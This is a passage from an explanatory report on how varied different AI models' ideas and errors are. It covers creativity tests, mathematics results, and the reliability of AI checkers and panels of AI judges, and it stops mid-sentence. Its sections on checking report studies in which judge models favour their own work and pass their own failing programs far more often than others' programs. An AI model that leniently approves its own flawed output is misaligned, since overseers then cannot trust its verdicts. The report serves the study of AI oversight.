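The models' answers were closer together than people's on every test. Each model looked inventive by itself, and the repetition showed only when Wenger and Kenett compared the answers. Some of the gap comes from how models phrase things. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the unusual-uses test, the gap halved, with distances of 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people.

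Using models from different companies added little variety. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between answers was 0.441 for five models from Meta's Llama family and 0.445 for models from different companies, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few models, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Professional philosophers disagree on many basic questions. Shi and Haupt's *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* used data on 277 of them to test how well seven models could stand in for them. The simulated philosophers disagreed much less than the real ones. Because the models were imitating other people, this result doesn't show whether they would take different positions of their own. But it suggests that giving each AI reviewer the role of a different expert will produce less disagreement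 than the real experts would.

Newer models may be improving in this respect. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found more varied information in newer models' answers than in older models' answers, though still less than in web search results. Letting the models look up documents increased the variety.

### Problems that only one model solves

A metaphor can be unusual without being useful. In mathematics, researchers can check whether a different idea is useful by seeing whether it solves a problem that other ideas cannot. If two models have different useful ideas, each should solve some problems that the other cannot solve in any number of attempts.

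FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) reports the results of running GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. Each further run added fewer new solutions, and the share of problems solved at least once seemed to be levelling off below 50%. Together, the models Epoch AI had tested solved 57% of the problems across all their runs. Epoch AI guessed that even endless runs of all these models would solve less than 70%.

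The other models therefore solved problems that more runs of GPT-5 probably would not have, and the mix scored at least seven percentage points higher. But part of the advantage came from other OpenAI systems in the pool. One of them, ChatGPT Agent, found the most solutions that no other model found, probably because it alone could search the web. A user could get that benefit by giving the same model a search tool.

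A model may also be the only one to solve a problem because of a lucky run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers 48 even harder problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs but eight in total, so it solved two problems in each run that it missed in the other. If the second run had come from another company's model, these four problems would have looked like evidence that the two models had different abilities. GPT-5 Pro also solved one problem in both runs that no other model had solved, which is better evidence. But this is only one problem, and OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions.

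Models have since moved on to problems that mathematicians had not solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model. A day earlier, the computer scientists Virginia Williams and Josh Alman had published a faster method for the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), they got the crucial idea from an Anthropic model. Together, the two companies' models had solved more than either company's models had alone.

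OpenAI's model might still have been able to find the 3SUM method. The two companies did not give their models the same list of problems with the same amount of computing. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, spent about three hours on each and solved roughly a tenth of them. It might have solved some of the rest on a second attempt. OpenAI's list of solved problems did not include the most famous problem in the field, whether P = NP, though Aaronson presumed that OpenAI had tried it.

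### Two proofs of the same conjecture

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The proofs are a rare chance to compare how two companies' models solved the same hard problem.

The conjecture is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have similar formulas with many more terms. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the conjecture implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows.

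The two VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show whether the models used the same idea. In July 2026, two teams had posted proofs of the same result in quantum encryption 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, both teams credited the same AI model with the central idea. Scientific American traced the coincidence partly to an open question that members of both teams had heard at the same institute that month. Near-simultaneous proofs can thus come from one model or from two. VP ≠ VNP was also so famous that both companies were likely to try it once their models were strong enough.

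The two theorems differ slightly. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of operations that each proof establishes. In both cases, it has the form

2^(c × (log n)^s)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent s is 4/3 in Anthropic's proof and 5/4 in OpenAI's. Any fixed power of n, such as n^k, equals 2^(k × log n) if the logarithm is to base 2, so an s above 1 is enough to exceed every such power when n is large. Anthropic's result is stronger because its s is larger. The two arguments must therefore differ somewhere, but perhaps only in how efficiently they apply the same idea.

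In *VP ≠ VNP*, Fortnow (2026) outlines Anthropic's method. The proof uses a variant of the mathematician Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to split the problem into two cases. It settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other by diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. Researchers in a long-running programme had expected to need algebraic geometry, but the proof uses almost none. Fortnow does not discuss OpenAI's method.

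*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the two proofs as similar in some of their ideas but different at some key steps, without naming the ideas or the steps. A second news report, by 新智元, says the two companies took different approaches. Both reports suggest a real difference in method, but a specialist would have to compare the main steps of the two papers to determine whether the proofs share a central idea. Repeated runs would also be needed to show whether each model usually takes its own approach.

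The second proof is also more useful if its ideas differ from those in the first. Both companies released versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step, so mathematicians don't need the second proof to be confident in the first. But Fortnow remarks that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving new theorems. A second proof helps with that only if it uses a new technique.

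### Other prompts and longer work

Most of the evidence that models share ideas comes from short answers to simple prompts. A model's first answer may be a cliché that it would replace if the user asked for something less obvious, so models might differ more than their first answers suggest.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with five other prompts. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. With the poet prompt, the combined answers of all 15 models became far more varied. By one measure, the number of independent directions in which their meanings varied rose from 44 to 120. This number rose by an average of 66% within a single model but by only 26% between the models' average answers, and another measure showed no increase between models. The new prompts seem to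 have made each model's answers more varied without making the models much more different from one another.

The variety of ideas also grew less than the variety of text. The most common idea's share of the answers Claude could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this rise could have been chance. Claude could not classify about 40% of the new answers.

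In other experiments too, prompts had only a limited effect on how much models' ideas differed. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as bold and original as possible, and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models on the unusual-uses test rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 between people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance slightly, to 0.49, so part of the gain may come from any unusual instruction. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual proposals more novel, but models from different providers still suggested similar things, mostly digital and technological innovations.

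Small differences between models could also add up over a long project. Suppose a project has ten stages, and two models choose the same approach at each stage 80% of the time. They will make the same choice at all ten stages only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, each the result of a long chain of steps, would fit this pattern if their methods really differ. But two runs of one model would also diverge. If they agree 90% of the time at each stage, they will make all the same choices in only 35% of projects. We should therefore expect different paths in long projects whether or not the models differ.

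Some findings suggest that models' ideas remain similar in longer work. *Argument Collapse* (2026) reports that language models make long-form public debate less varied. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems made up of several language models also lose variety in meaning. A fair test for research work would be to give several models the same open problem many times and have specialists sort the attempts by main idea, without knowing which model wrote each one.

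## When one model checks another: does a different family help?

The simplest way to use two models is to have one write an answer and the other accept it or object to it. GitHub and Microsoft both pair models from rival companies this way, expecting a checker from another family to accept fewer of the writer's mistakes. Two studies from the second half of 2026 found that the checker's family made little difference, but an earlier and larger study of problem solving found that checkers from other families helped most.

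### Two models judge the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues studied a version of this arrangement in which neither model writes anything. Two models separately judge the same claims, and they share an error when both accept a false one. The researchers tested 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. They used claims from five datasets on simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and whether film reviews were positive.

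Gorbett and colleagues compared families using probes rather than the models' written answers. For each model, they trained a probe, a small program that uses the numbers inside the model as it processes a claim to classify the claim as true or false. A mass-mean probe checks whether those numbers are closer to the average for true claims or for false ones. A logistic probe classifies the claim using logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

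| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False claims that both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors with both kinds of probe. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell by less than one percentage point with one kind of probe and rose by half a point with the other.

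The formula for joint errors explains why. Mixing families reduces only the extra overlap due to correlation, not the overlap expected from the two error rates. Also, two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs. They were less accurate than average, which raised the overlap expected from the error rates in those pairs.

Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the three larger families, where mixed pairs were about as accurate as same-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, the total overlap was 9.8% of false claims for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. The overlap expected from the error rates was about 5% for both, while the extra overlap fell from 4.9% to 3.8% in mixed pairs. With logistic probes, the total was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The one-point gain with mass-mean probes was no longer statistically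 significant among models of similar size, though few pairs remained in that comparison. Overlap in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of the two models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

Accuracy had a larger effect. Gorbett and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, after adjusting the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. Two models' answers were both wrong on 13.3% of false claims, while two mass-mean probes were both wrong on 9.1%. The probes' errors were just as correlated as the answers' errors, so almost all of the improvement came from the probes being right more often.

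### Finding shared errors without an answer key

To count shared errors, a researcher normally has to know which claims are false, but a user who knew that would not need a checker. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution that uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and a user can count such cases without knowing which claim in each pair is true.

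Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, they also both accept the true claim, and the check reveals the error. In the other four, they both reject the true claim, so their verdicts are consistent and the check misses the error. More data without answers cannot reveal these errors, because the same verdicts would be correct if the other claim in each pair were the true one.

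The check therefore gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors. On the models' own answers, it revealed 71% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. These figures were high partly because many of the models tended to answer yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. When corrected for this tendency, the figures fell to between 30% and 78%. The check works worst for models that have learned to treat opposite claims consistently. They rarely contradict themselves, so it finds almost nothing, however many errors they share.

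### An auditor from another family

In fact-checking, a checker can judge evidence that other models have selected. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 300 real-world claims. Every model received the same passages of evidence for a claim and could not search for more. In the simplest setup, one model gave the verdict. In a more elaborate one, called a Tribunal, two roles put forward quotations for or against the claim. An auditor then decided what each quotation showed, without seeing what it was meant to prove. A program turned the accepted quotations into a verdict or left the claim undecided.

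One comparison changed only the auditor's family. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights first filled every role, then Google's Gemma 4, a model of similar size, replaced it as auditor. If Gemma made different mistakes, it should have helped most on the claims that the Qwen model got wrong when judging alone. The all-Qwen Tribunal decided 52 of those claims and got 24 wrong (46%). With Gemma as auditor, it decided 59 and got 32 wrong (54%). The difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the other family helped.

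Pavlíček and colleagues also calculated error consistency, which is 0 when two sets of verdicts are right or wrong together only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 when their errors fall on the same claims. Between the Tribunal and the Qwen judge, it was 0.43 when the auditor was Qwen and 0.54 when it was Gemma. Among single judges, the large Qwen model's error consistency was 0.78 with Gemma but only 0.52 with a smaller, 9-billion-weight Qwen model.

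Much of this overlap seems to come from strictness. The large Qwen model answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, and the small one for 93. One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The small Qwen model and the human fact-checkers accepted this as support, but the large Qwen model and Gemma answered "not enough information". The two larger models' answers counted as errors, though the models had applied a stricter standard rather than misread the evidence.

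Pavlíček and colleagues then replaced the judge's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one. This improved the judge's results by 3 to 10 percentage points in all six arrangements they tried. The largest gain, from 156 correct verdicts to 186, came from using the reluctant large Qwen model as judge and proposer and the decisive small Qwen model as auditor. This arrangement also had the lowest error consistency between judge and Tribunal (0.34). The arrangement that used the small Qwen model throughout had the highest error consistency (0.65) and the smallest gain.

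A second opinion may therefore help most when its errors differ from those of the first, whether or not the two models come from the same family. But six arrangements, each run once and based on only two judges, are too few to establish this. The best pairing also did no better than the better judge alone, the small Qwen model, which gave 186 correct verdicts too. That model's advantage may be partly artificial, because Pavlíček and colleagues had developed their prompts with it.

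### Checking solutions to problems

The strongest evidence for using another family comes from tests of models that check whole solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. One model solved each problem, and another reasoned about the solution step by step and marked it correct or incorrect.

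They measured the checker's value by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a solver is right 70% of the time and 87.5% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy would improve by roughly this much if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues confirmed this by testing 12 models in all 144 solver-checker pairings, with up to ten attempts per problem.

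Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family than the solver, less when it was another model from the same family, and least when the solver checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Qwen3, one of the strongest families in the test, gained almost nothing from checking its own answers.

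Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, but only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check by the same model may therefore add little. Consistent with this, post-training made Qwen models better at checking other families' solutions, but also more likely to accept their own mistakes.

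Lu and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the solver's and checker's own solutions were in 108 pairings of models from different families. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted and the smaller the gain. Likewise, Goel and colleagues found that judges give better marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

Checkers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where anyone can test a completed grid against the rules without solving the puzzle. They helped less with factual questions, because confirming a fact usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

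However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of family, because some of the advantage of checking other families may come from weaker solvers. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is also strong, and a solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. The average for other families includes many weaker solvers, which make more mistakes for the checker to find. Those mistakes are probably also easier to find. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which 15 models both wrote and checked answers, and a strong writer's errors were much harder to detect than a weak writer's.

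The definition of a family could have the opposite effect, making the benefit of a truly different family look smaller. Lu and colleagues treated pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models as separate families, and their four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs. Some pairs counted as coming from different families were therefore closely related.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

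A model might check its own answers poorly because it favours them, or because it lacks the knowledge to spot their errors. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and had verifiable answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, without being told which model had written which answer.

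Judges that chose their own answers were often right. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, the largest Qwen model was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on general knowledge questions. Both results are possible because the model made relatively few mistakes. The second matters more when choosing a checker, because a checker's purpose is to catch wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers.

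Clear criteria don't remove the leniency. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared 12 models' judgments of whether computer programs would pass 5,685 specific tests with the actual results. It divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failing programs by the rate for unrelated models' failing programs. A ratio of 1 means the judge was no more lenient toward its own programs.

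| Judge | Its own programs | Programs by others in its family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two OpenAI models were also very lenient with each other, so replacing one with the other would not have solved the problem. For Gemma there was hardly any leniency to avoid. GPT-5 had a high ratio even though 97% of its verdicts were right. When a judge rarely passes other models' failures, even a modest number of mistakes about its own programs produces a high ratio.

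Strong models may also leave only subtle bugs that any judge would find hard to detect. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping programs according to how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains only part of its leniency. GPT-oss-120B's ratio in that group was only 1.1.

A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2. Some errors remained because judges from different families also passed some of the same failing programs. On tests that every program had failed, the five judges agreed more often than chance would predict. Since "fail" was always the right verdict on these tests, the extra agreement must reflect shared mistakes.

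Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies overstated how often judges favour their own work. A judge that cannot solve a question may choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. The researchers therefore compared the judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers. Only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant, although these accounted for about 90% of the total self-preference measured. Judges' leniency towards their own work seems real, but many individual cases may have another explanation.

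The remedy depends on the cause. If a judge favours its own work, a different model of similar ability should do better. If the judge can't solve the question itself, the user needs a more capable one, because an equally weak model from another company may well accept the same wrong answer.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the checker has to judge. Gorbett and colleagues always compared two different models, and neither had written the claims. Their result therefore does not cover a model checking its own reasoning, which is where Lu and colleagues found the smallest gain. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more when one model checks another's output, but that they did not test this. Much of the benefit of a second family may come from not letting a model check itself. If so, another model from the same family could provide part of that benefit, except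 in families whose members are as lenient with one another as the OpenAI models were.

The studies also differed in whether the checker could reason before judging. Gorbett and colleagues mostly used factual claims and short texts, and their models did not reason first. Pavlíček and colleagues also switched reasoning off. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the checker could work through the solution. A checker that repeats a calculation can find a mistake even if its training was much like the solver's. But a checker that has to judge a popular misconception immediately can rely only on what it has learned, and models from different companies may have learned the same misconception.

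Mixing families reduces the correlation between models' errors so little that a modest difference in accuracy can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a writer and a checker from the same family each accept 22% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found within families. About 11.0% of false claims will then get past both models. An equally accurate checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 9.3%. So does a checker from the same family that accepts only 17% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36. But if the checker from the other family accepts 30% of false claims, 11.5% get past both models, which is worse than with the original checker.

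Gorbett and colleagues recommend choosing a checker by measuring both its accuracy and the errors it shares with the writer, on material similar to what it will judge. For example, a company could collect answers from its chosen writer, have people mark them right or wrong, and give the same set to each candidate checker. The share of wrong answers that a checker accepts depends on both its ability and how much its errors overlap with the writer's, while the share of right answers that it rejects is its false-alarm rate.

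## How many independent votes a panel of AI judges contains

Users can also have several models judge an item separately and take a majority vote. To find out how many independent votes such a panel is worth, researchers give the judges items with known answers and measure how much their errors overlap.

### The first case for mixed panels

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the usual AI judge in 2024. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5). The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows how well their verdicts agreed with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

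| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets of questions, at less than a seventh of the cost. It also reduced favouritism, since a judge that overrates its own answers has only one vote in three. But the prompt may have made GPT-4 a weak baseline. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its background knowledge instead of comparing the two answers. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its agreement with people on Natural Questions from a kappa of 0.627 to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's.

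The panel beat its average member by 0.02 to 0.03 on every set. It beat its best member on two sets, by only 0.014 and 0.004, and Haiku alone did better than the panel on HotpotQA. The panel therefore helps users who don't know which judge is best, because picking one at random would, on average, get them only the average member's score. Those who have marked enough examples to identify the best judge could use it alone and save two-thirds of the runs.

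### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" neither implies nor rules out "The man is a professional musician". Two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use this format. In a third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labelled by 100 people, and counted the most common human label as correct. In a further test, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two answers to a request.

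| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the last column, Kohli counted how often each judge gave each label when a particular label was correct, then simulated the panel 10,000 times per item by drawing each judge's vote separately from these frequencies. The simulated judges made each kind of error as often as the real ones, but independently of one another. On MNLI, their majority vote was correct 22 percentage points more often than the real panel's.

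All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been unrelated, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature made little difference, leaving the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced the effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Unlike calculations, these items contain few steps to check.

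Mixing families also made little difference. The two OpenAI judges' errors had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta judges' 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven.

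### Hard items and disputed answers

To account for difficulty, Kohli measured how much the 100 people disagreed on each item and ran the simulation with separate error rates for items with low, medium and high disagreement. By this estimate, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. With ten groups of items instead of three, the figure rose to 13.5% on MNLI and to at most about a third on the other inference datasets.

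Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserves each judge's error rate and the effect of difficulty, but breaks any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation between errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

However, an item can be easy for people but hard for every language model, and these tests count the models' shared failures on it as unexplained overlap. Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own answers and found that it could account for most of the overlap between models.

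Some of the judges' shared errors may also be reasonable minority readings. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the label counted as correct. On average, 35% of people gave the same answer as the panel.

### What a unanimous verdict is worth

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time. When at least one judge dissented, the panel was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore informative, but much less than it would be with independent judges, whose unanimous verdicts would be wrong about once in 5,000 times instead of once in 11. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the same problem in fact-checking, where several judges may all accept the same altered fact, by sending the riskiest approvals to a further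 check against evidence.

Kohli estimated that ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same items, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate draws ten human labels at random for each item, so it ignores the habits of particular people. The scoring also favours people because it treats the most common human label as correct, so a mistake that most people make counts as right.

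### Cleverer ways of counting

Kohli tried to improve the panel by replacing the simple majority vote with three other rules. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without an answer key. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lowered it by 1.3 points on MNLI. The method can overestimate the reliability of judges that make the same mistakes, because they agree with one another.

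Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy on other items changed the result by at most 0.2 points. On MNLI, the judges' accuracy ranged only from 64% to 72%, so any five judges outweighed the other four, and a label with five votes always won, as it would in a simple majority.

The third rule also accounted for how much the judges' errors overlapped. It raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

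Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation between judges goes too far. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have raised accuracy by 6.5 points. The panel did poorly there partly because weaker judges outvoted a much better one. Finding the best judge requires an answer key, but so did two of Kohli's three rules.

Removing a judge sometimes helped more than changing the rule. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, while removing Llama 4 Scout lowered it by 0.1 points, even though Scout was slightly less accurate than Gemini. Gemini's errors largely duplicated those of Claude and GPT-4o, whereas removing Scout reduced the panel's effective votes more than removing any other judge did.

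### Why the count depends on what the panel is for

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the inference tests with 32 judges from ten companies, including recent models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Using more judges and newer models hardly changed the number of effective votes. But the panel is equivalent to a different number of independent voters if it is used for something other than reaching a correct verdict.

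| What the panel's answers are compared on | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong verdicts (effective votes) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Matching how people's answers divide (equivalent people) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Variety of deviations from people's answers (equivalent people) | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The middle row is for users who want to know how divided people are, for example about whether a comment is offensive. Suppose 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third. Li and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen people would reproduce this division as accurately as the panel does:

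equivalent people = (1 − sum of the squared human shares) / (squared distance between the panel's shares and the human shares)

They average the top and the bottom over all items before dividing. For this item, the top is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54. If all the judges choose the first label, the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.26, so the panel is worth about two people. If the judges split 80%, 20% and 0%, the squared distance is 0.06, so the panel is worth nine people. A panel that always gives the most popular answer can therefore get every verdict right and still estimate public opinion poorly.

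The last row measures how much the judges differ from one another. Li and colleagues subtract the human shares from each judge's answers and calculate how similar every two judges' deviations are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). For k judges,

diversity = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average squared similarity)

This formula has the same form as the one for effective votes, except that it squares the similarities before averaging them. Squaring makes them smaller (0.5 becomes 0.25), which raises the count. On MNLI, squaring the error correlations alone raises the count from 1.97 to 3.54. Using deviations from the human shares instead of right-or-wrong errors raises it further, to 4.23, partly because judges that choose different wrong labels no longer count as making the same error. The last step, converting the count into an equivalent number of people, changes it by only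 about 1%.

Squaring also removes the difference between judges that agree and judges that contradict each other. Suppose people are evenly split on every item, and two panels each consist of two pairs of judges, with the pairs unrelated to each other. The members of each pair always agree in the first panel and always disagree in the second. Both panels have a diversity of 2, but the first is unanimous half the time, while the second always splits two to two, which matches the people exactly. A high diversity number therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate panel.

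### Replacing strong but redundant judges

Li and colleagues also tested whether a panel can improve by replacing some of its best members. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. They did this on the three inference datasets and on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and 25% to 56% more diverse. They removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and last.

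For example, the seven most accurate judges on SNLI included two Gemini models and three Qwen models. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro (ranked first) and Qwen3.8-max (fourth) with Claude Haiku 4.5 (30th) and DeepSeek V3.2 (32nd) raised the panel's accuracy from 85.9% to 87.0% and its diversity from 2.8 to 4.2. Accuracy was 85.3% for the best single judge and 86.5% for a vote of all 32 judges.

Weaker judges can improve a panel if their errors are independent. Suppose three judges with 85% accuracy always vote alike, and two others with 80% accuracy make unrelated errors. The three form a majority, so they decide every verdict and the panel is right 85% of the time. Replacing two of the three with independent judges that are only 75% accurate raises the panel's accuracy to about 93%. Real models' errors always overlap to some extent, so actual gains are much smaller.

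The measured gains in accuracy may also be partly luck. Li and colleagues compared thousands of candidate panels for each case and measured their accuracy on the same 1,000 items used to choose among them. A gain of 0.1 points means one more correct item. When they repeated the selection on larger sets of inference items with six of the judges replaced, accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points, while diversity still rose by 24% to 48%. These results are better evidence that redundant strong judges can be replaced without losing accuracy than that replacing them improves it.

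Knowing which company made each judge did little to show which judges were redundant. For panels of nine, allowing at most one judge per company left the typical diversity at 3.4 on MNLI and raised it only from 4.5 to 4.6 on SNLI and AlphaNLI.

### How often a vote of three beats its best member

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Donghwan Kim tested every possible group of three models from pools of 20 to 30. The models answered questions themselves instead of judging answers.

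| Test | Groups of three | Vote beats the best member | Average change from the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 4,060 | 9.95% | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1,540 | 4.68% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue (combining facts from several documents) | 1,140 | 0.61% | −7.1 points |

In every group, at least one other member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong. But the other two outvoted the best member's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its mistakes.

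These percentages cover all possible groups, including many a sensible user would not choose. The models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 49% to 85%, so many groups combined one strong model with two much weaker ones. Panels of strong judges look better in Li and colleagues' results, where the five or seven most accurate judges together beat the best single judge on all three inference tests, though by no more than 1.6 points.

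The comparison is also strict on the vote, because it picks the best model using the same questions that test the vote. Donghwan Kim therefore repeated it, choosing the best member of each group on half of the questions and comparing it with the vote on the rest. The vote then won in 16%, 13% and 3% of groups. The MuSiQue figures are less realistic than the others because they count how many models were right, whereas a real vote would have to compare written answers without knowing which were correct.

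### Diversity scores that mostly measure weakness

Some common diversity scores are also misleading. One counts how often two models are not both right. Adding their error rates counts the questions that both get wrong twice, so
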